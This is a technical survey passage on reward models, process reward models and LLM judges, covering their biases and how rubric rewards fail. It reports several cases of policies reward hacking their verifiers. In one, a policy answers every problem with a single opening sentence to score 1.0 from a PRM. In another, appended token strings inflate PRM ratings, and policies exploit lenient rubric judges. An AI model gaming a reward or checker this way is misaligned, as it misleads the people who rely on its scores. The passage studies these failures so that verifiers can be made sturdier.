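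Other studies find even weaker links between benchmark accuracy and policy quality. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that, across another 17 reward models, accuracy on a multilingual version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on CARE, a benchmark closer to the paper's subject, explained more than 60%. A benchmark probably predicts policy quality better when it resembles the task the policy will do.

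Accuracy also ignores the distances between scores. A reward model could rank every pair correctly and still give all of a policy's answers nearly the same score. Such small differences barely change the policy unless the training algorithm rescales the rewards within each group of answers, as DeepSeek's does. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the variance of the scores correlated strongly with improvement in training, while accuracy alone sometimes did not. In one set of experiments, the average of the variance and the accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of 0.81 with improvement. Public benchmarks use answers from other models, so they cannot measure either quantity for a particular policy.

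A generative reward model's benchmark score can be misleading. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) trained a policy with each of two models that scored almost the same on RewardBench 2, RRM-32B at 88.5% and Qwen3-14B at 87.9%. (Both models compared answers in pairs, so these scores are not comparable with the Skywork model's.) The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 36.7% of the pairs it judged correctly, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues think the policy learned to exploit the superficial features behind such judgements.

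*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared a reward model before and after specialized training for that role. When the reward model reasoned before answering, which version was better depended on when the policy's training stopped. The policy using the trained version peaked at a rating of 803, on a scale like that of chess ratings, but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy using the untrained version was at 542.

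## Process reward models

A low score from an outcome reward model does not reveal which part of a solution is wrong. A process reward model (PRM) rates each step separately, so it can also locate the mistake. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), the rating of step $t$ is

$$p_t = \text{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$$

where $q$ is the question, $x_{1:t-1}$ the earlier steps and $x_t$ the step itself. The PRM needs the earlier steps because a line such as "So 5x = 6x − 14" is right or wrong only in relation to what comes before it.

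Ordinary text doesn't mark where one step ends and the next begins, so Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, fine-tuned the model that wrote their solutions to start each step on a new line. Their PRM, also a language model, rates all the steps in a single pass through the solution. After the last token of each step, it predicts a label (positive, neutral or negative) as the next token, and the step's rating is calculated from the probabilities of the labels.

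### Combining the ratings

Best-of-N selection needs one number per solution. The next table applies three common rules to invented ratings of three solutions, each with three steps.

| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | **0.80** | 0.80 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | **0.63** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.50 | **0.95** |

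Each rule picks a different solution, and the best rule depends on what the ratings mean. If each rating is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are, the product of the ratings is the probability that the whole solution is right. Lightman and colleagues used the product, which has a slight bias against long solutions. Three steps rated 0.95 each have a product of 0.86, and ten have a product of 0.60.

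In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) choose a rule for combining step ratings that suits each PRM. They use the minimum for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first error. For the Skywork-o1-Open PRMs, which estimate the chance of success after each step, they use the last rating because it takes the whole solution into account. Such a PRM might give an unusual first step in solution C a low rating, then give higher ratings once later steps show that it works. The last rating would be a poor choice for a PRM that looks for errors, because a final step can follow correctly from a wrong one.

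In Lightman and colleagues' tests, it made little difference whether a solution's score was the product of its step scores or the minimum. The product led to a correct solution for 78.2% of problems and the minimum for 77.6%. When neutral steps counted as negative, the minimum did slightly better. The choice matters more in reinforcement learning, which normally adds up the rewards of successive steps. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that a policy can then exploit any step that is rated too highly. A method called PURE replaces the sum with the minimum for this reason.

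### Step labels from people

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared process and outcome labels on GSM8K, using a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that was incorrect or would have to be undone to reach the right answer. Steps before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. The researchers removed about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. They trained the ORM on 96 solutions per problem, labelled using an answer key.

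They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with a right answer, how often a step was wrong.

| How the policy learned | Selection by | Wrong answer | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Filtering by final answer, as in STaR | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Filtering by ORM score | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |

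The process reward model (PRM) was barely better than the outcome reward model (ORM). The difference in their rates of wrong steps is much smaller than the disagreement between annotators. The PRM's 3.5% would be 0.5% if both annotators had to find an error and 6.5% if one was enough. The PRM had also started from the ORM's parameters, so it had learned from outcome labels too.

The policy's training method made a larger difference. A policy trained on solutions filtered only by final answer often reached correct answers through bad steps, and one such solution contains the statement "there are 2 days in a day". Filtering by ORM score removed many of these errors. The ORM's predictions agreed with 85% of the step labels but only 77% of the outcome labels, so it had partly learned to check steps without being trained on step labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct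 step is easier than working out the answer, and caution that this may not hold outside mathematics.

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with GPT-4, harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong answer but a high rating from the current PRM, since the PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. They estimate that selecting solutions this way makes each label as useful as about 2.6 ordinary ones.

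On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM's choice among 100 solutions was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote. However, the PRM and ORM had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a second experiment with smaller models. The large PRM replaced the human labellers and provided either step labels or outcome labels for the same solutions. Step labels produced a better verifier at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The experiment also suggests that Uesato and colleagues saw almost no difference because a few step labels and many outcome labels lead to similar performance.

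### Step labels from repeated completion

Human step labels are expensive, and Gupta and Joshi report that about 20% of those in PRM800K are wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with more sampling. They count a step as good if a model can still reach the right answer from it. A second model, the "completer", continues the solution $N$ times from step $i$, and a rule compares the resulting answers $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with the reference $a^*$. The step then gets either a hard label or a soft one:

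$$y_i^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad y_i^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_j = a^*)$$

Suppose the completer recovers from a faulty step 20% of the time. The hard label is then wrongly 1 in 59% of cases with 4 completions and in 97% with 16, while the soft label averages 0.2 with either number. When the researchers compared the labels with their own hand labels for 160 steps, hard labels were 86% accurate with 4 completions and became less accurate with more. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels as completions increased, but PRMs trained on either kind of label performed about equally well.

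An answer key and a rule produce these labels, which is presumably why *Search, Verify and Feedback* lists Math-Shepherd under golden annotations and rule-based checks. The verifier that rates new solutions is still a PRM. It rates whether a step is promising, which isn't quite the same as whether it is true, so a false but harmless step, like the one about Marie Curie's birthplace, can get a good label.

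Math-Shepherd beat an ORM by 0.7 to 1.4 points on GSM8K and by 1.7 to 4.1 points on MATH-500 in best-of-256 selection with three policies. When used as a reward for training Mistral-7B, it raised accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while the ORM raised it to 31.3%. On MATH, it also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute this to Math-Shepherd having four times as much training data, and to PRM800K's solutions being written by GPT-4 and so differing from those of the models they tested.

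Before reinforcement learning, the PRM selected a correct answer to 37.3% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote over the policy's answers. After training, the majority vote did better, at 42.3% to the PRM's 41.1%.

Developers have found other substitutes for human labels. AutoCV, which V and colleagues describe, rates a step by how much adding it changes an ORM's confidence. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets its labels from the proof checker Lean and uses them to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language.

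### Token rewards from outcome labels

PRIME, a method by Cui and colleagues, needs no step labels at all. Its theory comes from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024). A reward model learns only from whether final answers are right, but its score for a response $y$ to a question $x$ has a special form. The score compares the probability that the reward model $\pi_\phi$ assigns to the response with the probability from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Since the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the logarithm splits into one term per token:

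$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Each term is the reward for its token. If the scaling constant $\beta$ is 1, a token with a probability of 0.6 under the reward model and 0.3 under the reference model gets a reward of 0.69, and a token with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 gets −1.39. *AgentRM* (2025) interprets each term as the change in the expected outcome when the policy adds the token.

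In each round of PRIME, the policy writes solutions, a rule checks the final answers, and the results update both the reward model and the policy. This should help the reward model stay accurate as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi report that a PRM that isn't updated loses accuracy as reinforcement learning proceeds, much as Math-Shepherd did.

The outcome labels constrain only the sum of the implicit rewards, so the negative ones may not fall on the mistake. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which these rewards fit the training data as well as an ordinary PRM's but often generalise poorly. According to *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), this may be because they depend more on superficial features of individual tokens.

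### Step labels at equal cost

Step labels contain more information than an outcome label. In a ten-step solution, the first mistake can be at any of the ten steps or absent, so its position carries up to 3.5 bits, compared with 1 bit for whether the solution is correct. All the extra information comes from wrong solutions. If most solutions to a hard problem are wrong, an ORM learns little from one more failure, while a PRM also learns where the solution failed. Lightman and colleagues think this explains their results. It is also consistent with Math-Shepherd, whose PRM beat the ORM by more on MATH than on the easier GSM8K.

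Whether step labels are worth their cost depends on where the outcome labels come from. Without an answer key, a person has to read a solution up to its first mistake to know that it is wrong, which also locates the mistake. Lightman and colleagues had most labellers stop there, so that the step labels used to train a PRM would cost about as much per solution as outcome labels from a person.

With an answer key, outcome labels take almost no work to produce, so the same resources yield far more of them than step labels. None of the experiments above tests this properly, because they compare verifiers trained on equal numbers of solutions or on different datasets. Math-Shepherd beat an ORM by about 4 points when both were trained on 10,000 solutions. But it used eight completions from each step, which for a six-step solution is roughly as much text as 20 whole solutions. An ORM trained on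 about 20 times as many solutions might have caught up.

*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* supports the same conclusion. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to a reward model trained on outcomes did not improve it further. Those labels derive from the same answer key, though, so labels from humans or a proof checker might have added more. The case for collecting step labels is therefore weak for mathematics with known answers, but much stronger for tasks where someone has to read the whole output anyway.

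### How much of a rating is style

Tiwari and colleagues first tested PRMs on fixed solutions. Rewording a solution without changing its mathematics lowered the average rating by only 0.01 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 0.02 for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, so style seemed to have little influence. More worryingly, removing the question lowered the ratings by only 0.07 and 0.20. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) likewise concludes that reward models' scores depend mainly on whether a solution is coherent, and much less on whether it answers the question.

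Tiwari and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on problems from AIME 2024 with a PRM's rating as the only reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 4%. To measure the role of style, they reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems from AIME 2025.

| Solutions to AIME 2025 | Average rating |
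|---|---|
| Untrained policy | 0.246 |
| Trained policy | 0.641 |
| Trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% is not evidence of better reasoning either, since almost all the answers were still wrong. The 43% figure comes from one small PRM and a policy that was too weak for its problems, so it may be lower elsewhere. A fixed test can reveal little of this sensitivity to wording. Rewording hardly affected the ordinary solutions in one such test, though part of the contrast may be due to the larger Skywork model used there.

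Training against the Qwen PRM failed faster. Within 100 steps the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward is the lowest rating given to any step, which is high here because the sentence contains no mistake and the minimum rule does not penalise missing steps. The same PRM had resisted an attack that searched for strings of tokens to raise the ratings of flawed solutions. The smaller Skywork PRM did not, and 100 such tokens raised its average rating on new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen PRM's resistance to the minimum rule, since raising one step's rating does not raise the reward while another step's rating stays low.

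### Using a PRM only when every answer fails

An answer check is much harder to exploit than a PRM, but it gives the policy nothing to learn from when every sampled answer to a question is wrong. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this happened for 45.6% of MATH questions, and still for 39.9% after one pass through the training data. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses a PRM only for these questions. If some sampled answers are right and others wrong, the answer check alone determines the reward, and if all are right, the PRM is not used.

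When the PRM is on, the credit $c_{i,j}$ for step $j$ of solution $i$ is its own rating plus the ratings of all later steps in that solution. Each step's advantage compares this sum with the mean $\bar{c}$ and standard deviation $\sigma(c)$ over all steps in the group:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar{c}}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the rating of step $k$ and $S_i$ is the number of steps. In this invented example, a group has two solutions, both with wrong answers.

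| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution 1: ratings | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Solution 1: sums | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Solution 1: advantages | +1.59 | +0.13 | −1.16 |
| Solution 2: ratings | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Solution 2: sums | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Solution 2: advantages | +0.94 | −0.51 | −0.99 |

The opening steps have the same rating, but the one in solution 1 gets more credit because a better step follows it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a policy gains nothing by shifting or rescaling all the sums for a question equally. The proof does not cover padding a solution with extra steps. If ratings lie between 0 and 1, each extra step increases the sums of the steps before it.

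Agrawal and colleagues also tested the method's two parts separately. The next table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from their results.

| Use of the ratings | PRM alone, on every question | PRM only when all answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| One product per solution | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step | 21.7% | 27.8% |

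Training on the answer check alone gave 24.8%. Finer granularity added nearly 12 points when the PRM was the only source of reward, but only about one point when the answer check had priority. Most of the improvement therefore came from restricting the PRM to failed groups. With the product as the sole reward, accuracy on GSM8K was 31.16%, compared with 71.11% with the answer check.

The paper's abstract reports improvements of "about 20%" and 12%, which are averages of relative gains. In percentage points, the average gain over the answer check is 3.0 for the small policy and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter policy. Dr. GRPO, a revised training algorithm that uses no PRM, reached 26.6% with the small policy, so the benefit of the PRM is modest.

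To test for reward hacking, Agrawal and colleagues used a different PRM, Math-Shepherd, to score solutions to hard questions. VeriGate's solutions scored 0.142 on average and those of the policy trained on products scored 0.033, although fewer than 2% of either policy's answers were right. VeriGate seems to have exploited the peculiarities of its own PRM less than the other policy did. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that VeriGate still depends on a sensible division into steps and that they tested it only on mathematics.

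### PRMs that write critiques

*Search, Verify and Feedback* lists "Score" as the only form of result for PRMs, which is too narrow because some PRMs also generate text. V and colleagues include ThinkPRM, by Khalifa and colleagues, among verifiers that generate text. ThinkPRM is a reasoning model trained on synthetic data to judge each step. The PRM in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) writes a rationale for each step and then labels the step 0 or 1, so its results are both text and binary. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) treats generative PRMs as a separate category.

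Ratings can also produce a ranking. In one of Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the policy generated 96 candidates for the next step and continued from the one the PRM rated highest. The table lists all four forms for ORMs, and it should list the same for PRMs.

A program can check some steps without a model. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has the policy build its solution from operations with declared input and output types, and a program checks each operation against its declaration. These checks need no step labels, but they cannot assess a sentence of ordinary reasoning.

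A general language model can assess a reasoning step without being trained as a PRM. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings by Zheng and colleagues that the PRMs of 2024 typically failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Language models that were only prompted to criticise each step did better.

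## Language models as judges

Prompting a language model to evaluate an output requires a description of the job but no labelled data. The prompt contains the task and one or more outputs, and sometimes a reference answer or a rubric (a list of criteria for a good response). The model then writes a verdict.

Changing the judge's instruction is enough to produce each of the four verification forms. In the next table, the judge reads the earlier response about Marie Curie, labelled A. For the ranking, it also reads response B, which gives her birthplace as Warsaw. The verdicts are illustrative.

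| Instruction | Verdict | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Is every statement true? Answer yes or no. | "No" | Binary |
| Rate the accuracy from 1 to 10. | "7" | Score |
| Which response is more accurate, A or B? | "B" | Rank |
| List and correct any errors. | "Curie was born in Warsaw, not Paris." | Text |

The prompt also sets the granularity, since the developer can ask for a verdict on each sentence instead of the whole response.

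### Prompted, fine-tuned and reasoning judges

The language-model row of the table in *Search, Verify and Feedback* combines three designs: a prompted general model, which needs no extra training, and two kinds of trained judge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested all three with Alibaba's Qwen3 models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They treated the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as correct and measured how well each judge agreed with them, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

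1. **Prompted.** Qwen3-14B, which gave a score from 0 to 9 without reasoning first, reached an agreement of 41.7.
2. **Fine-tuned to judge.** After training on about 164,000 of the larger model's scores, the same model reached 87.8.
3. **Trained to reason before judging.** The smaller Qwen3-8B first learned to imitate the larger model's written reasoning as well as its scores. Reinforcement learning followed, and the agreement reached 89.3.

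In the reinforcement learning stage, a judge that gives the score $\hat s$ when the correct score is $s$ earns the reward

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

A 7 in place of a 9 earns 0.95, and an invalid score earns −1. This stage mostly taught the judge to follow the format, reducing its unusable outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

A rule computes the reward by comparing the judge's score with a golden annotation, so a rule-based verifier is used to train a language-model judge. *J1* (2025) extends this method to subjective requests by turning them into judging tasks with a known correct verdict. Its judges did better than the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on subjective requests, but worse on problems with checkable answers.

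A judge can also reach the right verdict for a bad reason, as RRM-32B often did in Lai and colleagues' experiments. The Chinese company StepFun describes a countermeasure in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). During the judge's training, a second model checks its reasoning and lowers the judge's reward if the logic is flawed. Policies trained with the resulting judge scored 0.5 to 3% higher on every benchmark.

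Typed decision models, which became popular in autumn 2026, do not write text, so they cannot supply a critique for the policy to use. Most are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each allowed answer. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, compared eight of them with ordinary judges. The typical language-model judge of 2026 cost 37 times as much as a typed decision model and took six times as long, mostly because it wrote an explanation.

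### LLM-as-a-Verifier

The method of Kwok and colleagues, which they call LLM-as-a-Verifier, belongs to the first design. Its core is the probability-weighted average score described earlier. The full method also averages over several criteria and repeated evaluations. The prompt contains the task, one criterion and two attempts, and asks for a score from 1 to 20 for each attempt. If $m_{c,k}$ is an attempt's average from evaluation $k$ on criterion $c$, its final score with $C$ criteria and $K$ evaluations of each is

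$$R = \frac{1}{CK}\sum_{c,k} m_{c,k}, \qquad m_{c,k} = \sum_{v=1}^{20} v\,P_{c,k}(v)$$

where $P_{c,k}(v)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the score $v$. In this invented example there is one criterion and one evaluation.

| | Probabilities of the scores | Most probable score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | 18 (60%), 16 (40%) | 18 | 17.2 |
| Attempt B | 18 (50%), 12 (30%), 8 (20%) | 18 | 14.2 |

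An ordinary judge reports a tie at 18. The averages favour A, because the model has much stronger doubts about B.

Kwok and colleagues compare attempts by rescaling the averages to between 0 and 1, here 0.85 for A and 0.69 for B, and applying the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives a 54% preference for A. Since the rescaled scores can differ by at most 1, the preference can never exceed 73%, even if the judge gives A a score of 20 and B a score of 1 with complete certainty. The preference works as a fractional point in a tournament, but it is not a realistic probability that A is better.

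More computation raises a judge's accuracy in three ways. Kwok and colleagues measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a successful attempt above a failed one on Terminal-Bench V2.

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 score token to 20 | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| From 1 evaluation to 16 | 74.7% | 77.5% |
| From 1 criterion to 3 | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

Using more score tokens preserves small differences in the model's assessment. Repeating the assessment averages out random variation, but not errors the model makes every time. The three criteria are whether the attempt meets the specification, whether its output has the right format, and whether the logs are free of errors. A judge that assesses all three at once tends to base its score on whichever stands out. The gains from more score tokens, repetition and separate criteria overlap, so the combined gain is smaller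 than their sum.

Comparing every pair of attempts takes many comparisons when there are many attempts. Kwok and colleagues arrange the attempts in a random ring and compare only neighbours, so that each attempt appears once in the first position and once in the second. They then compare all the attempts with the few leaders. With 20 attempts per task and three leaders, this method used 4,723 comparisons and chose a correct attempt 66.2% of the time. Comparing every pair used 13,111 comparisons and raised this to 67.4%. A single attempt was correct 52.6% of the time.

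The verifier chose among five attempts by GPT-5.5 with a stronger agent set-up, which raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench V2 from 83.1% to 86.5%. At least one of the five attempts was right for 92.1% of tasks, so selection achieved 38% of the possible gain. On SWE-bench Verified, the verifier chose among attempts by three different models and raised the average success rate from 76.1% to 78.2%, about a quarter of the possible gain. The best of the three models solved 76.8% alone. The method can also rate single steps. Using it to choose among nine possible actions at each step raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate on TauBench, a test of agents, from 48.7% to 55.7%.

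Many leading models do not expose their token probabilities, so Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write an analysis and gave it to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose probabilities they could read. With one evaluation, this method was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 74.9% for GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. However, the test counts a tie as a failure, and 10.9% of GPT-5.5's comparisons were ties. Settling them by coin toss would have raised its accuracy to about 80.4%, so the gain comes entirely from removing ties. In the database example described earlier, by contrast, the averages did much better than a coin toss.

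Other studies support averaging, with some qualifications. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by probability, consistently beat taking the most probable score. It also found that written reasoning concentrates the probabilities on one score, which leaves less information for averaging to use, and that removing the reasoning often improved accuracy. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that the best range of scores varies between judges and datasets, so a 20-point scale will not always be best.

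Kwok and colleagues also used the scores as an extra reward in training. On maths problems, adding them with a weight of 0.1 to an answer check let the model reach the same accuracy in about 10% fewer steps.

### Biases

A judge is biased if its verdict depends on something that should not matter, such as the order of the answers. Judges also change some verdicts when they receive the same prompt twice, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract the rate of these chance changes when they measure bias. If swapping two answers changes 12% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 4%, the excess due to order is 8 percentage points.

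Position bias has nearly disappeared from the newest general models. The excess due to this bias was 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, both judges from 2024, but at most 6 for five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. All eight typed decision models had the bias, with an excess of up to 24 points.

Models from 2025 and early 2026 varied more. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed 21 judges each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro deviated from this by 0.2 percentage points, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Repeating the same prompt does not reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts every time, including the biased ones. Asking in both orders and averaging the results removes the bias, but needs twice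 as many calls to the judge.

The evidence on length is less consistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and differences in length for any of their judges. But the correlation can be near zero even if a judge prefers longer answers in some pairs and shorter ones in others. Lukassen and colleagues padded one answer in each pair and found that all five judges from 2026 penalised the padding, even when the padded answer was better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of its judges preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. According to *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), judges that also read images are more sensitive to wordiness than to position.

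An answer's tone has a large effect on how judges rate it. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges on answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better answer had the emotional tone, a typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the language-model judges of 2026 were also biased by tone. Tone may not explain the whole drop, because the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear, and clarity was part of what made them better. Judges also marked down answers with invented citations, which may be good judgement. Lukassen and colleagues did not test real citations.

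Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs. It is hard to measure because a model's own output may really be better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. *Judging the Judges* found that preferences for a model family varied and did not always favour the judge's own family. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a label naming the author can also shift the verdict in either direction.

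Headline agreement figures can make judges look better than they are. Norman and colleagues compare raw agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance from the observed agreement $p_o$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.51. This correction explains only part of the gap, because with two equally common verdicts, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.70. Much of the rest is probably because the raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie. A judge's rank also depends heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels concern objective correctness.

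Judges that check answers against a reference tend to be too lenient. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MATH-500 in which a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones. Some judges accept outputs with no content, and larger judges do not reliably make fewer such errors.

### Rubric rewards

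A rubric replaces one broad question about quality with several narrow ones, which allows reinforcement learning on tasks without an answer key. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give each criterion $k$ a weight $w_k$, positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. The judge returns $g_k = 1$ if the criterion applies to the response and 0 if not. The reward is

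$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Suppose a user asks what to do about a headache after a bump on the head. The response lists vomiting as a warning sign and recommends seeing a doctor if the pain continues, but it also includes the false claim that a head injury is always harmless after one day.

| Criterion | Weight | Correct verdict | Lenient judge |
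|---|---|---|---|
| Names vomiting and confusion as warning signs | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends a doctor if the pain continues | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Recommends contact sport the same day | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The lenient judge misapplies the first criterion, because the response does not mention confusion. A better judge would correct this. The false reassurance does not lower the score under either judge, because no criterion covers it. Only changing the rubric or how the judge uses it can help with that.

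#### Misapplied criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of criteria in medicine and 76% in science, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on 92% in both. Every 25 steps, they checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and counted how many all three panel members rejected.

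| Judge in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | From 39% to 65% | From 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the policy's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score was still rising when training ended.

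The judges made three kinds of mistake. They accepted a response that met only part of a criterion (36%), credited a claim that the response never stated (35%), or accepted a response that made a related claim or was merely on the right topic (29%). GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes a similar failure, in which judges give high scores to empty assurances and generic safety advice when the required content is missing.

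#### Omitted criteria

Even with the stronger judge, training made the medical answers worse in important ways. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

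Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics encourage this because they mostly reward adding things. Criteria for whether the response contains something made up 90.2% of the weight, and the share satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5% during training. Criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%, and the share satisfied fell slightly. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The researchers did not train with rebalanced rubrics, so their evidence is only a correlation.

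The panel's verdicts without a rubric are also biased. Recent judges give padded answers lower scores, so some of the preference for the original model may be due to length. Length is unlikely to explain all of the preference, because the number of incorrect claims also rose.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the reversal to the weighted sum instead. With the same judge and criteria, changing only how the verdicts were combined changed the size of the reversal in medicine and dialogue. One alternative is to have the judge read the whole checklist and return a single score, which can then reflect faults that no criterion mentions. The two explanations are compatible, because a fault missing from the checklist doesn't lower a weighted sum.

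Another remedy is to make the rubric less predictable. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits criteria during training, and *MetaRubric* revises the criteria in response to the policy's errors.

### Reasoning judges as rewards

Liu and colleagues used their fine-tuned judges to train three small policies, which they evaluated with gpt-oss-120b. When the judges gave scores without reasoning, most policies eventually received the maximum of 9 from them, but the scores from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. A larger judge only delayed the fall. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b raised the judge's agreement from 87.8 to 89.7 but did not prevent the fall.

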